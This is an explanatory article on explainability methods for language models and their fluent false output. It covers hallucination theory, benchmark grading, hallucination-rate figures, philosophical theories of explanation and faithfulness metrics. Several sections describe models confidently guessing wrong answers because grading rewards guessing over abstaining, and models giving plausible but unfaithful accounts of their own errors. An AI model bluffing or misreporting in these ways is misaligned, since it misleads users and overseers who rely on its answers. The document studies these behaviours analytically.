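# Explainability methods for generative language models and whether they apply to fluent but false output

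## How do language models come to write false statements?

Explainability methods are techniques for finding out why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Researchers designed most of them for models that return a single label or number, such as a model that labels loan applications risky or safe. Generative language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, return open-ended text, and some of that text is fluent, confident and wrong. Most researchers call this "hallucination", though some philosophers prefer "bullshit". The neutral term "false output" covers text that is untrue or that the source given to the model does not support. Whether an explainability method can help with false output depends on how the model came to produce it, which in turn depends on how language models generate text.

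### Writing one token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a prompt and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software running the model picks one and appends it, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities from the longer text. The tokens it has already written are the prefix. If x stands for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the answer y, then the probability of the whole answer is a product over the steps:

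p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In a made-up example, someone asks a model for a person's birthday as day and month. The model assigns a probability of 5% to "03" as the first token, then 99% to a hyphen, then 6% to "07". The answer "03-07" therefore has a probability of 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.06, or about 0.3%, which is close to the one-in-365 chance of a blind guess. The software still has to produce an answer. It usually samples, meaning that it draws each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different dates on different tries. It can also take the most likely token every time, which makes the answer repeatable but no more accurate.

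Each factor in the formula measures how well a token continues the text so far, not whether the resulting statement is true. In a date of birth, "07" is a good continuation of "03-" whether or not the person was born in July. The most likely continuation is usually true when the training text repeats a fact many times, but the model writes just as fluently when the fact is rare or missing.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers until it assigns high probability to a very large body of text (formally, a low average of −log p). The result is a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training documents. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. People or other models rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. Both stages affect how likely the model is to produce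 "I don't know", which is a string of tokens like any other.

### A false birthday and an unsupported summary

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by asking DeepSeek-V3, then a leading model with freely downloadable weights, about their first author: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." They asked three times and received "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, as the real date is in autumn. The model could have declined to answer each time, because the prompt asked for a date only if it knew one.

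Longer answers can mix true and false statements. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the right university but an invented title and a year that was off by one. Two other models got all three wrong.

The birthday is a false claim about the world. A second kind of false output misreports a document that the user supplies. Suppose a user pastes in a short news item reporting that a town council voted to close the Mill Lane library in June because the roof needs costly repairs. The model's summary reads: "The council will close the Mill Lane library in June, citing roof repairs estimated at £240,000." The article gives no figure. The two kinds need separate treatment because checking the birthday requires knowing something about Adam Kalai, while checking the summary requires only the article. The £240,000 is unsupported even if the repairs really would cost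 that much. A summary can also repeat its source exactly and still be false because the source is false.

Kalai and colleagues mention that earlier work divides hallucinations into "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the prompt, and "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. The £240,000 figure fits neither label well, since it contradicts nothing in the article and may be true. For summaries, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the source supports the claim.

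### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model can write false sentences even when it is trained only on true ones. Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid.

They start from the set of all plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The sorting test is half valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half errors, drawn evenly from E. Any language model can take this test. One looks up the probability that the model gives a statement and counts the statement as "valid" if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model writes errors then obeys

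error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's own text is above the threshold and how often real text is.

The inequality holds because each way the sorter can fail implies that the model writes errors. The sorter passes an error when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of errors passed cannot exceed the chance that the model writes one of them. When the sorter rejects a valid statement, some real text falls below this threshold. A calibrated model's own output falls there equally often, and nearly all of that output must be errors, because the valid statements below the threshold are few and each has a tiny probability. The factor of 2 corrects for the test's even mix of valid statements and errors.

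For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates, one right date and one "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the error rate for sorting true dates from false ones is near one half, and the bound on false output approaches 100%.

The paper estimates how often a model will be asked a question that its training text never answered, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 recorded sightings are of species seen only once, about one in five of the next sightings should be of a species not yet recorded. Similarly, the estimate for a model is the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once.

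Suppose the training text holds 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's date, so the singleton rate is 20%. The theorem subtracts 2/364 for the date format and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for chance variation, where N is the number of examples. That leaves 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, so the model will give a wrong date at least 18% of the time, less δ. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum falls to under 8%, again less δ. These errors come from people whose birthdays the model never saw, and the singletons only help to estimate how many such people there are. The model may have memorised every birthday it saw once.

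A model could avoid false statements by always answering "I don't know", but it would then fit its training text poorly, since people in that text mostly state birthdays when the subject comes up. The δ in the formula reflects this pressure to fit the text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever it is not zero, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the fit. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that false output is inevitable only for base models. A question-and-answer database with a calculator attached, which returned "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood.

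The birthday theorem covers arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from any pattern. Models also make errors for other reasons. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, even though the word was in the question. The paper attributes this to a model poorly suited to the task, partly because such models read the word in chunks like D, EEP, SEE and K. Models also copy mistakes in their training text. The count of singletons has little bearing on the library summary, because the facts the model needed were in the prompt.

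### Why later training leaves guessing in place

Post-training reduces some kinds of false output and could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstention. Most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way and the tenth gives partial credit for abstaining.

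They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A wrong answer loses one point at t = 0.5 and nine at t = 0.9, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.5, guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of about −0.99. They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside dozens of others that reward guessing.

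This half of the account is weaker than the first. The arithmetic is correct, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker. Applying it to actual models assumes that developers train towards benchmark scores or something graded like them. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues do not test it by training one model under each grading rule and comparing the results. Separate experiments examine what happens inside a model when it guesses.

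### A rate is not a sentence

Both halves of the account concern how often false output occurs, and neither explains why DeepSeek-V3 wrote "03-07" on one try and "15-06" on another. The theorem would hold just as well if the model had written "22-02". The model may have written "01-01" because databases often use 1 January as a placeholder, but the proof is the same whether or not that was the cause. The pretraining result does not depend on next-token prediction or on any particular network design. Kalai and colleagues also warn against blaming an unlucky prefix such as "Adam Kalai was born on", because the errors come from fitting the distribution of text in the first place. Because the result holds for every possible mechanism, it cannot be used to identify the one that produced a given answer.

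### How often current models guess

The rate of false statements varies enormously between models. The most regularly updated figures for factual questions come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test, which has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm filtered the questions so that leading models would find them hard. Models work without documents or web search, and the firm instructs them to answer only if confident. A second model grades the answers. For example, when the question is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

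The firm's "hallucination rate" has a narrower meaning than the name suggests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right. A rate of 50% means that the model answered half of those questions wrongly and abstained or came close on the rest, not that half of all its answers are false.

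In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI.

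The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The figures marked "about" are the number of false answers each model gives per hundred questions, calculated from that score.

| Model (effort setting) | Correct, of all questions | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
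| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest rate in the table and also the most correct answers of any model tested. It fails to answer 21 questions in a hundred correctly, presumably the most obscure ones, and guesses wrongly on more than half of those. Argon fails to answer 52 correctly, but on almost all of those it abstains or gives a nearly correct answer. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows more, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

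These numbers are much better than those of a year earlier. Jackson and colleagues report that at the test's launch in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which comes to about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions. The scores are not strictly comparable because the question set has since changed. But the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so easier questions cannot account for the improvement.

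The spread fits the view that false output after post-training depends largely on what developers reward, though the test measures behaviour and cannot show its cause. Even a single model's rate can vary with its settings, as Gemini 4 Carbon's does, from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort. Grading has shifted a little in the direction that Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models by an overall index that gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to not hallucinating.

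These figures are not estimates for everyday use, where questions are mostly easier and many models can search the web. They also cover only errors like the birthday example. The test doesn't give models a source document, so it doesn't measure errors like the added £240,000.

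## What counts as an explanation of a model's output?

Someone who sees DeepSeek-V3 give "03-07" as Adam Kalai's birthday might ask, "Why did it say that?" The question can mean at least five different things, and a good answer to one may be useless to someone who meant another. Philosophers call what an explanation sets out to explain its explanandum. This question leaves the explanandum too vague for an explanation to be wrong about it.

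### Five things the question can mean

Someone asking for an explanation may want to know which words in the prompt led to the answer. The prompt asked for the format DD-MM, which is presumably why the model wrote "03-07" and not "3 July". Anyone can check this by changing the format in the prompt and running it again. But nothing in the prompt suggests July.

The asker may instead want a cause in training. Kalai's birthday was probably rare or missing in the training text, the model learned what a date looks like from other people's birthdays, and later training may have rewarded guessing. The direct way to check such a claim is to change the data and retrain the model, which is far too expensive for one answer.

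A researcher might be more interested in the internal mechanism, meaning what the model computed between reading the prompt and assigning a probability to "03". Training sets the model's weights, and the mechanism is how the model uses those weights to process this particular prompt. To test a claim about the mechanism, a researcher changes an internal component and checks whether the model still gives a date.

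In conversation, "why did you say that?" is often a request for evidence. If a colleague says the office shuts at four on Friday, a good answer is "there was an email". No good evidence exists for "03-07", because the date is wrong, though some web page may contain the same mistake. Anyone can look for evidence without examining the model, so finding a document that supports an answer does not show that the model relied on it.

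Finally, the asker may want a speaker's reason. Miller's (2017) survey of research on how people explain things to each other, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them that way. A "what for?" answer about the birthday might be that DeepSeek built the model to answer questions, but nobody at the company designed it to say 3 July. An answer like "it was trying to be helpful" attributes a purpose to the model itself. Whether models have purposes is disputed, and Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the usual ways of inferring beliefs or intentions from a model's internals are too fragile to settle the question.

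Explainability methods provide different kinds of information. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) covers feature attribution, which scores the words of the prompt, data influence methods, which examine the training text, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the model's internals. Retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to use, supplies evidence. Researchers call all of these "explanation", so a user who wants a source can easily get a heat map of the prompt instead.

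### Causes make a difference

Answers about the prompt, the training and the mechanism are all causal, and most theories of causation define it by what would have happened otherwise. On the interventionist account, associated above all with James Woodward, X causes Y if intervening to change X, while leaving everything else alone, would change Y. A barometer regularly falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Similarly, a pattern of activations (the numbers a language model computes as it processes text) may regularly accompany false answers without producing them.

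Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned this idea into a formal model. Miller gives their definition informally, as three conditions. Take the instruction "DD-MM" as the candidate cause and the model's answering in digits as the effect:

1. Both the cause and the effect actually occurred. The prompt contained the instruction, and the model answered in digits.
2. With a different value for the cause, the effect would not have occurred. If the prompt had asked for the date in words, the model would not have answered in digits.
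3. The cause contains nothing irrelevant. "The instruction plus the name Adam" fails, because the name makes no difference to the format.

The second condition is hard to apply to sampled text because the same prompt may or may not produce "03-07". One remedy is a probabilistic version of the theory, in which a cause is anything that raises the probability of its effect. In the made-up birthday example, where "03-07" has a probability of 0.3%, anything that raised the probability to that level from a lower one counts as a cause, even though the answer was still unlikely.

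### "Why this and not that?"

Miller argues that when people ask why P happened, they almost always mean why P happened instead of some Q. He calls Q the foil, and people usually leave it unspoken. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton as saying that a good answer must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q", meaning a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

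A true answer can be useless if it misses the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, recall the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said that he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything.

For the birthday, each foil calls for a different answer:

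| Why "03-07" and not … | The likely difference |
|---|---|
| "3 July"? | The prompt asked for DD-MM |
| the real date, in autumn? | The training text gave the real date rarely or never |
| "I don't know"? | Training that favoured guessing, and whatever mechanism resulted from it |
| "15-06"? | The random draw |

The last row gives no reason why the model chose 3 July rather than another date. The prompt, the training and the network were the same when DeepSeek-V3 answered "15-06", so none of them can be the difference that Lipton's condition requires. An explanation can still account for the probability of each date, but the choice between them was due to chance.

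Foils, the alternatives that an explanation contrasts with the actual output, were easier to handle in older systems. Miller's running example is a program that labels pictures as spider, beetle, bee or fly. Each label has only three possible foils, and an explanation of why a picture was labeled spider and not beetle can cite eight legs instead of six. A language model's output has far more foils because the model could have written almost anything, including something vague and true. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

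People are fairly good at guessing which foil a questioner has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 participants 15 short stories with questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?" One group chose which of three foils the questioner meant. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The chosen foils correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82), compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. On this evidence, people work out the foil by looking back from the outcome and considering what would have been less surprising.

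Language models varied in how well they did this. Llama-3.1-70B picked the most popular human answer in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. Choosing at random among the three options would also give about 5. Newer models may well do better, and a multiple-choice test about everyday stories differs from a conversation about a wrong date. Still, a chatbot that explains its own answers has to guess the foil.

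*Explaining Explanations in AI* reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that explanation is fundamentally contrastive, and thinks traditional theories can handle contrasts anyway. The disagreement matters little in the birthday case. One can ask why the model gave a date rather than "I don't know" or, without the contrast, why it answered at all. Either way, someone has to specify which feature of the output needs explaining.

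### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For a refused loan, an example is "the bank's model would have approved you if your income had been £2,000 higher". *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which a counterfactual for an input x with output ŷ is a modified input for which the model gives a different output. Researchers usually also want the smallest possible change, because an applicant would learn little from being told that an extra £1 million would have been enough.

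*Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, cites this as a good example of a clearly stated aim. Many other methods have settings whose meaning nobody has specified. In the paper's survey, 23.5% of respondents said they had not known which explainability method to choose, and 26.5% said it was unclear how to set the parameters.

The definition works less well for generated text. It looks for the smallest change to the prompt that yields a different output, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in response to the same prompt. Outputs can also differ as strings while making the same claim, as "3 July" and "03-07" do. The obvious fix is to sort outputs into classes, such as "gives a date" and "declines", and compare how often each occurs over many runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly recommends that tests of faithfulness not treat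 a single run as definitive.

Suppose the model gives a date in 95 runs out of 100, and adding "a wrong answer loses nine points" to the prompt cuts this to 20. The lack of a penalty in the original prompt would then be a reasonable counterfactual explanation of why the model answered instead of abstaining, but it wouldn't explain why the date was in July.

### What the listener already believes

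These accounts concern the model and its output, but several authors think that an explanation also depends on the person who receives it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) points out that interventionists tend to motivate their theory by the usefulness of causal information, yet leave the listener out when they develop it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) includes the listener by defining an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand the thing being explained, in a given context and with a given goal. This definition is a useful checklist because it requires the explainer to say who the explanation is for. But it depends mostly on what "understanding" means, and unless understanding requires truth, a comforting fiction would count as an explanation.

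In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) propose a definition inspired by counterfactual explanations. They argue that the definition must also account for the listener's prior belief in each fact the explainer could offer.

The birthday shows what the addition buys. Imagine two people puzzled by "03-07". A librarian assumes that chatbots look up facts in a database. An engineer knows that this one doesn't, and is surprised only that it ignored the words "if you know". Suppose that three facts are true:

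- The model has no reliable record of Kalai's birthday.
- Its training rewarded guesses over abstentions.
- The prompt asked for DD-MM.

Each of these facts passes a counterfactual test, because changing it would probably have changed some feature of the output. A purely counterfactual account therefore gives no reason to offer the librarian and the engineer different facts, but their prior beliefs do. The librarian needs to know about the missing record, because it overturns the assumption that made the answer surprising. The engineer already believes the record is missing and needs the fact about rewards. The format instruction helps neither of them, since both can read the prompt. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) takes the similar position that a person needs an explanation only when their beliefs did not lead them to expect the output.

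So the definition works well in this case, though prior belief can hinder an explanation as well as help it. The fact that would teach the librarian most is also the one the librarian is least ready to accept. The definition also creates a practical problem, because if the quality of an explanation depends on who hears it, a developer cannot write one explanation of an output and certify it for everybody.

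Mahon and colleagues use their definition to argue that good explanations of language-model outputs are hard to produce, and the birthday case supports their argument. A public chatbot answers millions of strangers and has little information about what each of them believes. Many of the relevant facts concern activations, about which most people have no prior beliefs. An explainer can translate these facts into ordinary terms, for instance by labelling some activations "unfamiliar name", but *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) warns that such abstractions can look like the model's own concepts when the explainer has supplied them.

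### Truth, faithfulness and plausibility

A convincing explanation may still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

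The truth of a model's output is independent of whether an explanation of that output is faithful or plausible. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) lists "truthfulness" beside faithfulness and plausibility, but defines it as a property of explanations and then describes it as a property of outputs. It is better to keep the two separate, because an explanation can accurately describe how a model produced a false output.

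Suppose a misprint in the news item says the Mill Lane library will close in May, when the council voted for June. A user pastes in the article and asks when the library will close, and the model answers "in May". The proposed explanation is that the model took the month from the article. When someone changes "May" to "August" in the article, the answer changes to August. The explanation is faithful, at least as far as it goes, even though the answer "in May" is false.

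Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the reverse case, a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. A user might ask for the capital of Australia, get "Canberra", and see "capital" highlighted. The highlighting looks sensible but has no connection with how the system reached its answer. Such an explanation can be useful without being faithful, because users would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions.

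A false output can also come with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. If the user asks where the birthday came from, a chatbot could reply that 3 July appears on Kalai's university page. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that when a model explains its own wrong output, the explanation may still be coherent and misleading. The random draw, by contrast, faithfully explains why the model wrote "03-07" and not "15-06", but few people would find that explanation satisfying.

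Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to involve no human judgement at all, because people easily mistake plausibility for faithfulness. They argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they ask researchers to measure how faithful each one is.

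It is not entirely clear what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg write of the model's "true reasoning process" but found no consistent, formal definition of faithfulness in the literature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reply in effect that faithfulness is well defined for causal explanations of a network's internals if, as they hypothesize, networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. For the library misprint, the weaker standard of correct prediction is enough, and the explanation met it by predicting what would happen if the month changed.

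### Does a false output need a different kind of explanation?

There is a good argument that whether an answer is true makes no difference to what explains it. DeepSeek-V3 falsely gave Kalai's birthday as "03-07". Suppose his birthday really were 3 July and the training text still never mentioned it. The model would have run the same computation on the same prompt and given "03-07" the same probability, so whatever explains the false answer would explain the lucky guess equally well. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise say that researchers should be able to interpret incorrect predictions "just the same as correct ones". They add that tests of faithfulness should not use the right answers at all, because people may then judge an explanation by what the model ought to have done.

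The opposing argument starts from the foil. A person who asks about a wrong birthday usually wants to know why the model gave that date instead of the right one, and this question makes no sense for a true answer. True answers can also be explained partly by the facts they state, which is impossible for false answers. A model outputs "Paris" as the capital of France partly because Paris is the capital and so many documents therefore name it. If the capital were Lyon, the documents and the model's output would presumably name Lyon. Kalai's birthday has no such connection to the output "03-07". If the training text never mentioned the birthday, the model would have given the same date even if Kalai had been born on another day.

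Both arguments succeed, because they address different questions. An explanation of why the model produced this string need only describe the model, and the same kind of explanation applies whether the string is true or false. Explaining why the model got the date wrong also requires facts about the world.

The second argument does not quite separate true outputs from false ones, though. A lucky guess depends on the facts no more than an unlucky one does. The misprinted closing date has much the same explanation as a correct date would have had. In both cases, the model repeats what the article said. For someone trying to explain an output, it matters more whether the model was guessing or repeating a source than whether it was right. An explainability method could in principle distinguish guessing from repeating a source, but the month in the article would have to be checked with the council.

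## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

Most tests of faithfulness change something the explanation identifies as important and measure how much the model's output changes. If a heat map marks three words of a prompt as decisive, deleting them should change the output more than deleting three others. Such tests are much harder to apply to generated text than to a single label.

### Removing the important parts

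*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced deletion and insertion tests for image classifiers. The explanations it tested were maps that scored each pixel's importance to the predicted label. The deletion test removes pixels, most important first, and records the label's probability after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a smaller area is better because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

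The same procedure works for a one-word answer. In an invented example, the misprinted article gives May as the month when the Mill Lane library will close, and the model answers "May" with a probability of 0.80. Methods A and B each rank the article's words by importance, and someone deletes the words in each order:

| Share of the article deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
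| Probability of "May", method A's order | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "May", method B's order | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The area under the curve is about 0.28 for A and 0.57 for B, so A found the words that mattered.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmarks for explaining text classifiers, use two related measures:

comprehensiveness = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without the top-ranked words)

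sufficiency = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | top-ranked words only)

If the top-ranked words are the first quarter removed, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 for A and 0.02 for B. If A's quarter of the article alone gives "May" a probability of 0.76, A's sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04. Despite the name, lower sufficiency is better. Both scores depend on how many words count as top-ranked, so DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

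They also score a random ordering of the words for comparison, which had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 on movie reviews. The classifier's attention weights, which control how it combines information from different words, scored 0.129. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text, scored 0.187. Yet the attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, so choosing between the two by agreement with people would have favoured the less faithful one. Petsiuk and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A classifier may recognise a car by the road beneath it, and a map that correctly highlights the road would score poorly against a human annotation that marks the car.

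### Generated text has no single score

A classifier's label has one probability, but every token of a summary has its own. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call any function that turns generated text into a number a "scalarizer". Their main one keeps the original answer y fixed and averages the log probabilities of its n tokens under an altered prompt x:

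S(x) = (1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Some companies provide only a model's text, not its probabilities. In that case, Monteiro Paes and colleagues run the model on the altered prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the old one.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) scores an answer by the exponential of its average token log probability, whereas *DeltaTrace* (2026) adds up the log probabilities without dividing by length. The choice matters a great deal when a long answer contains one wrong word. Suppose a 20-token summary of an article wrongly gives the month as "May", and deleting the month from the article makes that token ten times less likely while leaving the other 19 unchanged. The summed score reflects the full tenfold drop, but after averaging and taking the exponential, the drop is only 11%. A similarity measure might barely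 change, since two summaries that differ only in the month are almost the same text. For a false statement, it is better to score the tokens that make the false claim, so the person asking for an explanation has to specify the claim.

Each of these scores concerns a single answer. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that researchers should instead measure how a change to the prompt shifts the whole distribution of answers. This measure suits answers that vary from run to run, as the birthday did.

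### Broken sentences and unequal deletions

Deletion also creates inputs unlike those the model saw in training. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that restoring an oval patch of a picture onto a plain background could make a classifier answer "balloon". With text, deleting "May" might leave "will close the library in because the roof". If the answer then changes, the cause may be the broken grammar rather than the missing month.

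Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a gentler procedure that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024. ("Decoder-only" is the standard design for models that write one token after another.) Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding. The procedure treats the token's importance score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that embedding, and replaces the embedding with zeros otherwise. It then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved. If D is that distance and D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

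soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D) / D₀, or zero if this is negative

A high value is good here because it means the kept tokens preserved the model's prediction. Soft comprehensiveness uses the opposite probabilities, so important tokens tend to be removed, and divides the resulting distance by D₀.

Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in this procedure. A method that gives every word a high score keeps most of the text, so the prediction stays much the same whether or not the scores are any good. On movie reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132. They scored better than six established attribution methods, which kept between 8 and 21 words and had soft sufficiencies between 0.032 and 0.089.

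Huang and Chan fix this by making every method keep the same expected share of the text, π. They raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals π, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.04 average 0.34, but their square roots (α = 0.5) are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

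They applied the corrected test to versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three classification datasets and two in which the models write open-ended text. For the open-ended text, they averaged the scores computed at every fifth generated token. Random scores now came last for sufficiency on both models, with 0.427 against 0.459 to 0.505 on one and 0.365 against 0.419 to 0.467 on the other. The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring, because random scores beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other.

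Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but that lead depends on one dataset of yes/no questions, BoolQ. When their published figures are averaged without BoolQ, value zeroing is slightly ahead on both models. Value zeroing blanks out one token at a time and is much slower than Grad-ELLM.

The methods also did better than random scores only when π was above about one half. An explanation that needs more than half of the prompt to beat chance has not done much to narrow down which words matter. Huang and Chan do not know whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the most important words wrongly. They acknowledge that zeroed embeddings are still unlike natural text, so their correction makes the comparison fairer but does not make the inputs realistic.

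### Predicting the model's behaviour

Deletion tests require an explanation to score each part of the input, but many explanations are sentences, such as "the model took the month from the article". Simulatability works for both kinds of explanation. It measures how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of explanations.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a typical protocol. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed one. The predictor then tries again with an explanation of the original answer. The value of the explanation is the gain in accuracy:

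gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose the explanation of "03-07" is that the model makes up a date when asked about a little-known person. The changed questions ask for other people's birthdays, and the prediction is whether the model will give the right date, give a wrong date or decline to answer. If prediction accuracy rises from 55% to 80%, the gain is 25 percentage points.

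*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) stresses that it is essential to compare predictions made with the explanation to predictions made without it, because many outputs are easy to predict anyway. The choice of changed questions matters for the same reason. If they were all about Shakespeare and Einstein, nearly everyone would expect correct dates, and even an excellent explanation would not improve the predictions.

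An explanation that helps people predict a model's behaviour is not necessarily faithful to how the model works. For example, "The model makes up birthdays for people who have no portrait online" might predict its behaviour well, since obscure people seldom have one, but portraits have nothing to do with how a text model works. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness, separate from faithfulness.

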